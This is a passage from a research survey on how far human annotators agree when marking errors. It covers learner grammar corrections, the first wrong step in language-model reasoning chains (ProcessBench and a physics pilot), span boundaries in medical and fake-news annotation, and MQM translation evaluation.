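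Scores rise with more annotators partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone who chose the same valid correction, but also because it is more likely to include someone who overlooked the same errors. The rise from 0.46 to 0.73 therefore doesn't measure how much of the original disagreement was between equally good corrections.

A grammar checker's score can depend on which annotator serves as the reference. CAMB, the best system in a 2014 competition, scored 0.31 against one of the ten annotators and 0.24 against another. These two annotators had made the competition's official corrections.

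Agreement also depended on the type of error. When an annotator was scored against nine others, F0.5 was just under 0.90 for noun number ("result" for "results") and for subject-verb agreement. It was much lower for word order, word choice and conjunctions. Bryant and Ng think the main reason is the number of possible corrections. Fixing a verb that doesn't agree with its subject usually means adding or removing an "s", but there may be many good replacements for a badly chosen word.

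The annotators' correction counts suggest another reason. The counts ranged from 95 to 162 for subject-verb agreement and from 22 to 187 for word order. Annotators whose counts differ by a factor of eight must disagree about whether many sentences need a correction at all, not just about which correction is best.

Palma Gomez and Rozovskaya found a similar pattern in Russian, where annotators agreed most often on spelling and grammar and least often on punctuation and word choice.

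### Judging one preposition at a time

Bryant and Ng argue that statistics such as kappa suit grammar correction poorly because they count different valid corrections as disagreement. Tetreault and Chodorow had earlier tested how much disagreement remains when corrections don't have to match, in *Native Judgments of Non-Native Usage* (2008). They showed two annotators sentences from student essays with each preposition highlighted, and the annotators judged whether each one was correct, wrong or unnecessary. If several prepositions would have worked equally well, the annotators could say so, and the researchers counted the student's choice as correct.

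This was a fixed-unit judgment, so the annotators didn't have to find the preposition or decide where the error began. They had trained on 2,000 examples while the researchers refined the manual. The researchers periodically gave both annotators the same examples. After removing those with spelling or other grammar mistakes nearby, the researchers had 1,336 prepositions to compare.

| First annotator | Second: unnecessary | Second: wrong | Second: correct |
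|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong | 1 | 42 | 20 |
| Correct | 4 | 33 | 1,213 |

Raw agreement was 0.952, mostly because the students had used so many prepositions correctly, and kappa was 0.63. Of the 123 prepositions that at least one annotator rejected, both rejected only 60. One annotator rejected 86 and the other 97, so their F1 for finding errors was 2 × 60 / (86 + 97), or 0.66. They gave the same reason for 59 of the 60 prepositions they both rejected.

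Nearly all of the disagreement was therefore about whether the student had made an error, not how to correct it or where it began and ended. Native speakers evidently differ in what they accept, although some rejections may have gone unmatched because someone overlooked the error.

Judgments about articles seem to be similarly consistent. *Inter-rater reliability testing of article error* (2013) gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 for whether learners had used articles correctly.

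Tetreault and Chodorow also removed one preposition from each of 200 well-written encyclopedia sentences and had two native speakers fill in the blanks. The two chose the same word 76% of the time (kappa 0.70). Their choices were also acceptable when they differed from the encyclopedia's. This supports Bryant and Ng's argument about valid alternatives, but in the essay study the annotators disagreed even when alternatives counted as correct.

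### Accepting another annotator's corrections

Rozovskaya and Roth (2010), in *Annotating ESL Errors*, measured agreement without requiring annotators to make the same changes. Three native speakers of North American English corrected sentences by learners from nine language backgrounds. The researchers took 100 corrected sentences from each annotator, mixed them with new sentences and gave them to the other two. A sentence counted as accepted if the second annotator changed nothing except punctuation.

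They did this because they wanted sentences to sound like a native speaker's, and there are many ways to achieve that. If one annotator writes "a vital role" where another would have written "an important role", comparing their marks would count this as a disagreement. But a second annotator who reads "a vital role" has no reason to change it.

Annotators accepted between 37% and 83% of each other's sentences, with an average of 63%. Much of the variation came from differences in strictness. The first annotator accepted 79% of the second's sentences, but the second accepted only 37% of the first's. Unlike F1, the result depends on who judges whose sentences, so one figure can't describe how well a pair agrees.

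Rozovskaya and Roth also compared the two annotators who had reviewed the same sentences after a first annotator corrected them, and found kappas of only 0.16, 0.23 and 0.40. Bryant and Ng cite these figures as evidence that native speakers disagree even about whether a sentence is correct. But the first annotator must have removed most of the obvious errors, so agreement on the original sentences would probably have been higher.

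Researchers have since used the method for other languages. In Rozovskaya and Roth's *Grammar Error Correction in Morphologically Rich Languages*, the second annotator left 68.5% of one Russian annotator's sentences unchanged and 91.5% of the other's. The figures for Ukrainian in *UA-GEC* (2021) are 64% and 75%, and the average for Czech in *Czech Grammar Error Correction with a Large and Diverse Corpus* (2022) is 83%.

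Two projects measured agreement both by acceptance and by comparing corrections. *New Dataset and Strong Baselines for the Grammatical Error Correction of Russian* (Trinh and Rozovskaya, 2021) used short texts from a language-learning website. *ErAConD* (Yuan, Pham and colleagues, 2021) used learners' typed conversations with an English chatbot. The table lists them with three earlier essay studies and includes average sentence lengths calculated from each study's word counts.

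| Study | Words per sentence | Sentences accepted | F0.5 when comparing corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozovskaya and Roth, English essays | 24 | 37–83% | – |
| Bryant and Ng, English essays | 23 | – | 0.46 |
| Rozovskaya and Roth, Russian essays | 17 | 68.5% and 91.5% | – |
| Trinh and Rozovskaya, short Russian texts | 12 | 90.0% and 97.4% | 0.67 and 0.70 |
| Yuan and colleagues, English chat | 10 | 95.9% and 96.2% | 0.37 and 0.47 |

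The two methods gave very different results on the chat data. One annotator made 168 corrections and the other made 116, but only 59 matched. F1 was therefore 0.42, although each annotator accepted about 96% of the other's sentences. Some of the unmatched corrections must have been alternatives that both found acceptable. In other cases, one annotator may have corrected something that the other would have accepted with or without the change.

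The two figures also measure different things. Acceptance counts whole sentences, including those that needed no correction, whereas F0.5 counts individual corrections and gives no credit for leaving correct text alone. A high acceptance rate shows that one person was satisfied with another's finished text, not that the two would have marked errors in the same places.

Sentence length may explain some of the differences between studies. Rozovskaya and Roth point out that each additional kind of error gives annotators another chance to disagree. Additional words have the same effect. If a second annotator has an independent 1% chance of changing each word, 90% of ten-word sentences will stay unchanged, but only 79% of 24-word sentences will. In the table, acceptance rises steadily as sentences get shorter. The studies also differ in language, annotators and type of text, so length is unlikely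 to be the only reason.

Reviewers may also accept a correction because it is already there, when they would otherwise have chosen something else. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) studies this anchoring bias in people who labeled the grammatical structure of learners' sentences, and treats experience as reducing it. Rozovskaya and Roth mixed corrected sentences with new ones and didn't tell reviewers which were which. This should have helped, but a sentence that already read well could still influence them.

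Whether annotators accept a corrected text can depend as much on their instructions as on the quality of the corrections. Palma Gomez and Rozovskaya asked two new annotators to make Russian sentences sound natural and fluent while keeping as much of the original as possible. In 100 sentences that an experienced annotator had already corrected, one changed another 7.4% of the words and the other 7.8%, more than the 6.8% that the experienced annotator had changed in the full set. The new annotators seem to have treated as errors some awkward phrases that the experienced annotator had let stand.

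F0.5 between these three annotators ranged from 0.42 to 0.51, well below the 0.67 and 0.70 that Trinh and Rozovskaya found for Russian. The earlier annotators marked individual errors instead of rewriting sentences, which could explain much of the gap, though the texts also differed.

### Agreeing on what to highlight

A pilot study shows how much agreement can improve when annotators discuss their differences. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, wanted to build software that explains mistakes to learners. Two of the researchers, who had both taught English, worked separately on already corrected sentences from EXPECT. For each mistake, they chose one of 81 error tags, highlighted the words that a comment to the learner should cover and wrote the comment. They could also reject an example.

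They did this in three batches, discussing their disagreements and updating the guidelines after each of the first two.

| Measure | Batch 1 (114 examples) | Batch 2 (114) | Batch 3 (228) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tag, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Error tag, exact match | 63% | 69% | 76% |
| Highlight, exact match | 18% | 52% | 54% |
| Highlight, word-level F1 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
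| Whether to reject, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The biggest improvement was in the highlights, after the researchers rewrote the section of the guidelines on highlighting between the first two batches. One of their examples is "We put down the fire", where the learner should have written "put out". Only "down" is wrong, but the guidelines recommend highlighting "put down" because a teacher would explain the two words together.

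Exact matches on highlights rose from 21 out of 114 to 59 out of 114, which is far too large a change to be chance. Error-tag matches rose from 63% to 69% between the same two batches, which could easily be chance, although the rise to 76% in the third batch is more convincing. When one researcher rejected an example and the other didn't, the pair scored 0, so part of the improvement in tags and highlights may have come from better agreement about which examples to reject.

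These results show that clear rules can greatly reduce boundary disagreement, but not that people became better at finding errors, because the two annotators could see each error and its correction before they started. They had also worked on the project together and discussed their earlier differences. A stronger test would give the final guidelines to new annotators.

People who know the correction can still disagree about what was wrong. In *ArabiGEE* (Elhady, Kallas and colleagues, 2026), two researchers were given 1,000 Arabic word errors with their corrections and chose explanations for each from a detailed list they had designed themselves. Their answers differed for 28% of the pairs. When they reviewed the differences together, they attributed about 60% to oversights, such as a missed label or a forgotten rule. The rest came from different interpretations, often over which of two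 closely related explanations applied. Oversights therefore affected about 17% of the pairs, even though neither researcher had to search for the errors.

### Essays with both grades and marks

The fairest comparison would use essays that several people had independently graded and several people had independently marked for errors. None of the well-known public essay collections has all of this.

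The First Certificate in English corpus contains 1,244 corrected scripts from a graded English examination. Wang and colleagues note that only one annotator corrected them, so the scripts can't be used to measure agreement on where the errors are. The test essays from Write & Improve, an online platform for learners, have five sets of corrections. Each essay also has a level on the Common European Framework of Reference, the scale from A1 to C2 that language teachers use. Researchers can measure agreement between the corrections, but not between judgments of an essay's level, because each essay has only one.

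PERSUADE, a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students, has both overall grades and marked spans. But the spans are parts of an argument, such as claims and evidence, rather than errors, so agreement on them would not show whether people can find the same mistake.

An overall grade also depends on ideas and organization, so it would be an imperfect comparison for grammar marks even if the essays had two sets of each. A separate grammar score would be a closer comparison. ELLIPSE, a set of about 6,500 essays by English learners in American schools, has grammar scores and overall grades but no error marks.

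Bryant and Ng's ten sets of corrections are the closest available source of grammar marks for this comparison. Researchers could count each annotator's corrections per essay and use the totals as a rough overall judgment, much as MQM does for translations. But the essays were all of similar quality, so the correlation between annotators could be low even if they judged each essay carefully. A better test would use essays that range from very weak to nearly perfect and report agreement within narrow bands of quality as well as across the whole range.

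## Finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics or science problem. The final answer alone doesn't show whether that reasoning is sound or where it fails. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked model-written solutions that ended in the correct answer. They found errors in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. To locate an error, researchers usually number a solution's steps and ask people to identify the first wrong one. They often use these labels to train or test other models.

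### Why researchers ask for the first error

Once a solution contains a mistake, people can reasonably disagree about whether the later steps are correct. Zheng and colleagues describe a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, then applies valid algebra to the wrong value. One annotator might reject every later step because its numbers are wrong, while another might accept them because each follows from the one before. Annotators who are asked only for the first error don't have to judge these later steps.

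Finding the first wrong step also takes little more work than judging the whole solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that without an answer to check against, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. In most of the project, labelers stopped at the first bad step.

Researchers who label every step need a rule for steps that come after a mistake. In *AudioProcessBench*, a study of reasoning about sound recordings, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a later step as wrong if it adds a new error, treats an earlier error as fact or reinforces the faulty line of reasoning.

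Choosing a numbered step is a fixed-unit judgment, so annotators can't disagree about where a mark begins and ends, but someone still has to divide the solution into steps. Zheng and colleagues found that some models wrote many short, incomplete steps and others wrote long paragraphs that combined several, so they had a language model divide all the solutions again more uniformly. As with sentences and claims, annotators can choose the same long step but disagree about which claim in it is wrong.

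Numbering doesn't settle which step is wrong. In an invented example, a model counts the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5:

1. There are 33 multiples of 3, the largest of which is 96.
2. There are 20 multiples of 5.
3. Six numbers are multiples of both.
4. The total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 49.

The largest multiple of 3 is 99, and the total should be 47. One annotator might choose step 1 because it contains a false statement, although no later step depends on it. Another might choose step 3 because the step doesn't justify the number six, even though six is correct. A third might choose step 4, where the answer goes wrong. All three would agree that the solution contains an error but disagree about which step to mark.

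### Six annotators and 18 physics solutions

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez et al., 2026) measured this kind of disagreement in a pilot study. Language models wrote numbered solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The lead author labeled nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then worked independently on 18 solutions to six other questions.

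| What the annotators judged | Average agreement between pairs |
|---|---|
| Whether the final answer was correct | 0.930 |
| Whether the solution contained an error | 0.859 |
| The first wrong step, exact match | 0.434 |
| The first wrong step, within one step | 0.643 |

These are raw figures, and people are more likely to agree by chance on a yes-or-no question than on one step out of ten. If half the solutions contained errors and annotators guessed, they would agree on whether there was an error 50% of the time. If they picked steps at random in a ten-step solution, they would choose the same one 10% of the time. Correcting for these rates gives about 0.72 for whether there was an error and 0.37 for its exact location, so chance doesn't explain the whole gap.

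Counting near misses as agreement makes chance agreement more likely. Two people who choose at random from ten steps land within one step of each other 28% of the time. If 37% of pairs truly agreed and the rest chose at random, exact agreement would be 0.434, as in the pilot, and agreement within one step would be 0.547. The observed agreement within one step was 0.643, so some annotators probably chose neighboring steps for good reasons, but chance could account for about half of the increase over exact agreement. Yeadon and colleagues give a similar warning about their tests of AI monitors, where allowing a one-step difference raised the chance rate more than it raised the monitors' scores.

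The pilot was small. Its six annotators form 15 pairs, so one confusing solution could lower agreement in every pair. The pilot is still the most direct evidence available on how often people independently choose the same first error in difficult reasoning.

The main study doesn't provide a second estimate of human agreement, because nearly every solution that physicists labeled had only one human annotator. They labeled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models separately debated where the first error was in each. When the labeling and the debate both identified a step, the two steps matched 51.4% of the time, but this figure measures agreement between people and models.

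### Which false step counts

When the pilot annotators discussed their answers, the largest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then drops it. Yeadon and colleagues decided that abandoning an approach is not an error, but that a false statement made along the way is. For example, if a model applies conservation of energy incorrectly and then switches to another method, annotators should mark the incorrect step even though the model never uses its result.

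Yeadon and colleagues also asked annotators for the first false step rather than the one most responsible for a wrong answer. In their example, a body falls from height R, but the model writes 2R in step 2 of its solution and uses 2R consistently from then on. In step 7 it makes a separate mistake that determines the final number. Annotators should choose step 2. Yeadon and colleagues argue that finding the most consequential error would require a further and less reliable judgment about what caused what.

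This is a sensible way to make labels more consistent, but the labeled step may be harmless. In the main study, 24 solutions reached the right answer despite an error. Only two of those errors seriously undermined the argument for the answer. The others were in side remarks, in calculations that didn't affect the result, or in reasoning that the model abandoned or corrected. The rule on exploratory reasoning resulted from the pilot, so 0.434 doesn't measure how well people agree when they have that rule.

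Other projects define the first error differently. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked for the first "major mistake" in solutions to grade-school problems. *FaithSieve* (2026) is about errors in mathematical proofs.

| Source | What annotators should look for |
|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | The earliest false statement, even if the model corrects it later. Missing justification is not enough. |
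| Zheng and colleagues | The earliest error, which can include a missing condition or a missing but necessary justification. |
| Lightman and colleagues | The earliest step that is wrong, unreasonable or hard to verify. |
| Uesato and colleagues | The earliest step that gives incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. |
| *FaithSieve* | The earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. |

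In the invented solution, Yeadon's rule selects step 1, because it wrongly calls 96 the largest multiple of 3. Under *FaithSieve*'s definition, an annotator could ignore that remark and choose step 4. Without the remark, Yeadon's rule would select step 4, while an annotator following Zheng's definition might choose step 3 because it lacks an explanation. First-error labels from different projects therefore don't always describe the same thing.

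### Simple tasks and supplied evidence

People can agree almost perfectly on the first wrong step if the task is simple enough. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had at least three people check each of 1,200 solutions, 300 for each of four kinds of problem. The annotators had no special expertise. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.979 for sorting words alphabetically, 0.984 for arithmetic, 0.996 for logical deduction and 0.998 for tracking objects as people swap them.

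In one word-sorting solution, the list to be sorted includes "hypochlorite", but the ordering in step 4 omits it. Anyone who compares the two lists can see the mistake. Tyen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because the errors were likely to be unambiguous, so the results show how much agreement is possible under favorable conditions.

The difference from the physics pilot is due more to how much an annotator has to know and work out to check each step than to the number of steps. The word-sorting solutions averaged 11.7 steps, and the faulty physics solutions in Yeadon's main study were about as long, with a median of 10 steps when the answer was right and 12.5 when it was wrong. But a single physics step can depend on an assumption that only a specialist would question.

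Agreement was also fairly high in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, by Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), which used questions that require facts from several passages, such as which of two films has the director who was born first. Annotators had all the relevant passages and judged whether each step followed from them or from earlier steps. Two people independently judged each of 12,101 steps. They agreed on 95.1% of them before disagreements were settled, with an alpha of 0.726.

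Most steps were sound, which inflates the raw figure. Chu and colleagues therefore also report agreement on unsound steps alone, which was 0.754, using the same calculation as F1 with steps as the units. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports only raw agreement, of 89% to 93%, between annotators who looked for errors in solutions to puzzles. Two people who each rejected 10% of steps at random would still agree on 82% of all steps.

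Rare disagreements about individual steps can still affect many solutions. Chu's annotators disagreed about the soundness of only 4.9% of steps, but 22.9% of the responses contained at least one disputed step. These responses averaged fewer than five substantive steps. If annotators disputed each step independently at the same rate, about 40% of ten-step solutions would contain a disputed step.

Chu and colleagues had also excluded 434 of 1,300 questions after two people checked them, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the passages didn't connect the necessary facts. The agreement figures come from after this screening but before adjudication, so they show how well people judge steps when the question is clear and the evidence is in front of them.

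### Whether there is an error and where it is

The best comparison between detection and localization comes from a different kind of text, instructions for everyday tasks. *How2Everything* (2026) tested whether language models can write them. Three annotators listed the critical failures (problems that would stop someone from reaching the goal) in 200 procedures. Agreement (alpha) was 0.593 on whether a procedure had any critical failure and 0.307 on where the first one was. The people, texts and measure were the same for both, so this is good evidence that the location of a failure is harder to agree on than its presence.

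Some of these failures have no obvious location. One procedure for selling a share of an apartment leaves out a required 30-day wait after the seller notifies the other owners. An annotator could mark the omission at the step for sending the notice, the next step or the step for completing the sale. In another procedure, one step is to cut a board into five equal pieces, and a later step refers to the largest piece. Either step could be the mistake, as in the contradictory sentence about the bridge. The researchers used only the yes-or-no label, partly because agreement on it was higher.

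Even the yes-or-no question can be difficult when errors are rare. Uesato and colleagues had two people check solutions to grade-school problems from ten models, using only solutions with the correct final answer. For each model, they give the share of solutions in which both people found an error and the share in which at least one did. For one model the figures were 4.6% and 19.6%. F1 can be calculated from these two numbers:

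F1 = 2 × both / (both + at least one) = 2 × 4.6 / (4.6 + 19.6) = 0.38

With 200 solutions per model, the figures for all ten models correspond to about 48 solutions that both people rejected and 272 that at least one rejected, which gives an overall F1 of 0.30. The mathematics was easy, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed. When the answer is right, one person may miss a small error in the working that the other notices, or may notice it but not consider it a major mistake. The published shares don't distinguish between these explanations.

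### Agreement as mathematics gets harder

*ProcessBench* shows how expert agreement changes with difficulty. Three experts independently looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert and, if necessary, a fifth, until three agreed. The table shows how often the first three all agreed. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and the other three collections contain competition problems.

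| Problems | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement fell steadily in both columns. It was much lower for solutions with an error, where experts had to agree on which step was wrong as well as on whether there was a mistake. Harder problems also had longer solutions. The faulty ones averaged 8.6 steps for Omni-MATH and 5.3 for GSM8K, so length may explain part of the decline. But even on GSM8K, a third of the faulty solutions needed a fourth expert.

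Zheng and colleagues gave the experts reference solutions because annotators who were unsure of the right approach had been hesitant and slow. Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers the correct final answer but withheld reference solutions, which they thought might bias people toward one method. A reference solution probably helps experts agree, but some of that agreement could come from experts comparing a solution with the reference instead of checking its reasoning.

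### What happens when researchers discard disputed cases

The percentages in the table leave out the most contentious solutions. If no three of the five experts agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution. They discarded about 30% in total, nearly all for this reason. Agreement across everything the experts checked is

overall agreement = (1 − d) × agreement on retained cases + d × agreement on discarded cases

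where d is the share discarded. The first three experts were unanimous on 66% of the retained solutions when the eight groups in the table are combined. They were unanimous on almost none of the discarded ones, so the overall figure is about 0.70 × 66%, or 46%.

Unanimity among three people is a stricter test than agreement between two, but the published figures also put limits on pairwise agreement. For the faulty Omni-MATH solutions, all three pairs agreed when the first three experts were unanimous. When a fourth expert was needed (25.6% of cases), only one of the three pairs had agreed, and when a fifth was needed (26.6%), either one pair or none had. Average pairwise agreement on the retained solutions was therefore between 56% and 65%. If Zheng and colleagues discarded 30% of this group too, the range for all solutions would be 39% to 56%. The 43% in Yeadon's pilot falls within that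 range, which suggests that the low figure wasn't just a result of the pilot's small sample of 18 physics solutions.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, handled disagreements through discussion as well as by discarding solutions. They collected solutions to science and logic problems, and three annotators looked for the first error in each. When the annotators disagreed, they read each other's answers and reasons, then either changed their minds or wrote a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided again. Sun and colleagues discarded a solution if all three still gave different answers, or if its final answer was wrong but the annotators had judged every step correct. Altogether, they discarded about 15% of the solutions.

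They report that all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the remaining 3,595 cases, and two out of three agreed on the other 23.6%. The first figure may be too low, because their results for the nine subjects average 80.8%. Both 76.4% and 80.8% describe labels after discussion and filtering. If the annotators had not all agreed on any of the discarded cases, the rate of unanimous agreement across all cases would be about 65% using the lower figure, or 69% using the higher one. Agreement before discussion must have been lower still, unless no one changed their mind.

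Sun and colleagues removed every case without majority support, so all the retained cases have it. This would be true even if annotators had chosen steps at random. A published agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of cases discarded and the level of agreement before discussion.

Filtering can also happen before people see the solutions. In *AudioProcessBench*, two human annotators agreed on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time in a sample of 200 solutions. But Zhao and colleagues drew the sample only from solutions where two AI models had already agreed about every step. They reviewed the other solutions separately and discarded any for which three people gave three different answers.

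## Why marks differ and how to bring them closer

Discarding disputed cases raises published agreement but doesn't help anyone find an error. Researchers can also change the task, and the change that helps depends on why the marks differ. A second reading may help an annotator who overlooked an error, but it won't help when two annotators noticed the same contradiction and each marked a different one of the two conflicting passages.

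### Overlooked errors

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (October 2025), researchers at Google had professional translators revise existing marks on news translations from WMT 2023. Three translators had already marked each segment independently. One then revised his or her own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Nobody told them whose marks they were revising.

| Result of the revision | Own marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Another's marks, Chinese–English | Another's marks, English–German |
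|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81% | 83% | 62% | 67% |
| Changed | 8% | 6% | 13% | 12% |
| Deleted | 11% | 10% | 25% | 21% |
| Added, relative to the original number | 30% | 41% | 59% | 55% |

Translators who returned to their own work deleted about one mark in ten and added three or four new ones for every ten they had made. They had evidently missed many things they themselves considered errors.

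The revisions also brought different people's marks closer together. The researchers compared marks that one translator had made and then revised with marks that a second translator had made and a third had revised, so nobody contributed to both sides. Character F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. Longer lists of marks overlap more by chance, which could explain part of the gain. But agreement on which of two translations was better, which doesn't depend on where the marks are, also rose, from 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese–English and from 0.57 to 0.66 for English–German.

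A rough calculation suggests that missed errors aren't the only cause of disagreement. If annotators differed only because each missed errors at random, F1 between two equally thorough annotators would equal the share of errors that each one finds. Given how much the lists grew, F1 should then have risen to about 0.39 for Chinese–English and 0.43 for English–German. The actual gains were about two thirds of those predicted, perhaps because some of the added marks were matters of taste.

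This remedy requires a second round of expert work on every segment, and even then F1 stayed below 0.4.

### Unclear boundaries

The clearest evidence on boundaries comes from medicine, where annotators marked descriptions instead of errors. For *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (Nye, Yang and colleagues, 2018), annotators highlighted the words that described the patients, treatments and outcomes in 5,000 abstracts of clinical trials. Crowd workers marked every abstract, and people with medical training also marked 200 of them. Lee and Sun (2019), in *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations*, then calculated F1 between pairs of annotators under three matching rules.

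| Marks on the same 200 abstracts | Same start and end | Same start or end | Any shared word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, patients | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Experts, treatments | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Experts, outcomes | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Crowd workers, patients | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Crowd workers, treatments | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Crowd workers, outcomes | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Experts mostly marked the same descriptions but disagreed about where each one ended. Their F1 for outcomes doubled when any shared word counted as a match. Crowd workers disagreed about more than boundaries, since their F1 stayed below 0.45 even under the most lenient rule. Better boundary rules would have helped the experts far more than the crowd workers.

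*MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared strict and relaxed matching on false statements. Two annotators read a fake news story beside the real story it was based on and marked every detail that differed. On 30 stories, F1 was 0.76 under the strict rule and 0.85 when any overlap counted as a match. On another 30, after the annotators had settled one common type of disagreement, the scores were 0.70 and 0.85. These scores are high for free span marking, probably because the annotators had the real story to compare.

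The strict rule in *MisSpans*, called "exact" matching, still gives credit for partial overlap. If one annotator marks "cause serious long term" and another marks "long term side effects", Liu and colleagues divide the words into three pieces and count the shared piece, "long term", as a match. F1 is then 0.5, whereas Lee and Sun's exact rule would give 0. Boundary disagreement in *MisSpans* may therefore be greater than the gap between its two scores suggests.

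Many projects tell annotators to mark the shortest span that contains the problem, but annotators can still interpret this rule differently. Nye and colleagues asked crowd workers for minimal spans in a later stage of their project, and the workers still differed over how much context to include. Liu and colleagues added more specific rules, such as leaving out prepositions at the start or end of a span. The rewritten guidelines for comments on learners' English also show that detailed rules can work. Writing such rules takes several rounds of practice and discussion, and some of the resulting boundaries will be arbitrary.

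Even detailed rules may not settle how many spans to mark. One fake story in *MisSpans* says that a footballer's "multitudes of supporters are happy to see him vindicated at last". In the real story, fans objected to his return after a murder conviction. One annotator marked almost the whole statement as an invention, while the other marked "multitudes of supporters" and "vindicated" as separate distortions. Liu and colleagues considered both answers defensible and chose the shorter spans in such cases.

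Fixed units eliminate disagreement about where an error starts and ends, which is part of the reason scores varied so little in the clause-by-clause judgments of long summaries. However, fixed units don't show which words in a unit an annotator objected to.

Researchers can also merge overlapping marks after the annotators have finished, as in the study of story summaries. Merging takes no extra annotation time, but it can make agreement look better than it is. If one annotator highlights a whole paragraph, everyone who marked a word in that paragraph will appear to have marked all of it.

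### Errors with no single place

Some tools provide a "missing" tag for omissions. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) gives the example of a student who hates "classes on fine arts and literature". The German translation says only that the student hates art and literature. An AI system had marked words in the sentence, and the annotator replaced that mark with the "missing" tag.

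If annotators mark omissions with a single tag for the whole segment, two people who notice different omissions will appear to agree. A marker inserted where the text is missing records the omission's position, but it has no width, so it doesn't count toward character F1.

When two distant passages contradict each other, annotators could highlight both and link them as one error. All three annotators of the bridge sentence could then have recorded the same conflict between the two dates and "a decade". Liu and colleagues did something similar by having annotators explain each altered detail in writing, using a template that quoted the real story and then the fake one. This tied the false span to the passage it contradicted.

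Liu and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar the two annotators' explanations were and got scores of 0.81 and 0.92 out of 1. The shared template must have raised these scores, since explanations that use the same sentence pattern will look alike even if the quotations differ. Paired marks also take longer to make, and they don't show which of the two passages is wrong.

An experiment in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much annotators can leave unrecorded when they have no way to link passages. The researchers created incoherent Korean documents by taking each segment from a different translation system, so names, terms and levels of politeness could change from one segment to the next. Ten professional translators marked errors under ESA in these documents, in ordinary ones and in isolated segments,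 producing 18,420 annotations.

Translators made almost as many marks in the coherent documents as in the mixed ones, averaging 2.31 and 2.37 per segment. They didn't place more marks near the joins either, since about 50% fell in the first or last fifth of a segment in both kinds of document. The mixed documents scored slightly higher on average, 86.9 against 86.1. Yet three people who compared 102 pairs of passages correctly chose the coherent one as the work of a single translator 87.3% of the time.

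Kim and colleagues conclude that annotators can perceive the inconsistency but have nowhere to record it in ESA. The comparison doesn't fully establish this. The three readers saw both versions together and had to choose the more consistent one, while the ESA annotators saw one version and had no particular reason to look for changes of style, so some may not have noticed them. A test that added paired marks to ESA, without otherwise drawing attention to consistency, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

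Written corrections help when an error has several possible repairs. In the student's sentence about "a vital important role", the corrections show that two annotators objected to the same pair of adjectives, although they changed different words. But people can also disagree about which corrections match.

### Strict and lenient annotators

Some annotators mark every awkward phrase and others mark only serious mistakes. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how to stop such differences from distorting comparisons between translation systems. They collected nearly 140,000 segment annotations for English–German and English–Chinese, with three professional translators marking every system's version of each document. After reading the marks, they suspected that most differences came from how strict each translator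 was, since one translator's minor error was often another's major one.

Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these annotations. They measured how often a repeat study ranked every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study in the same order.

The most effective method was to have the same annotator mark every system's translation of a document, so that the annotator's strictness affected all systems alike. For English–German, this roughly doubled the chance of a stable result compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each annotator the same number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though usually less.

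Standardizing each annotator's scores helped most in badly designed studies and made a modest difference when the same person already judged every version. The evidence on how to divide the work was mixed. English–German results were more stable when annotators shared it equally, but English–Chinese results were more stable when a few annotators did most of it.

Careful assignment costs almost nothing, but it makes rankings more stable without making the marks agree.

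Marking two translations side by side changes the marks. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* compared ordinary MQM with a version in which translators saw two translations of the same text and marked errors in both. The same three translators handled each text under both methods. The table shows how often a translator marked an error the same way when it appeared in two systems' translations, and how well different translators agreed on which of two translations was better.

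| Measure | Chinese–English, separate | Chinese–English, side by side | English–German, separate | English–German, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same span for a shared error, translations shown together | 27% | 68% | 45% | 79% |
| Same span for a shared error, translations not shown together | 27% | 47% | 46% | 64% |
| Krippendorff's alpha for the better translation | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

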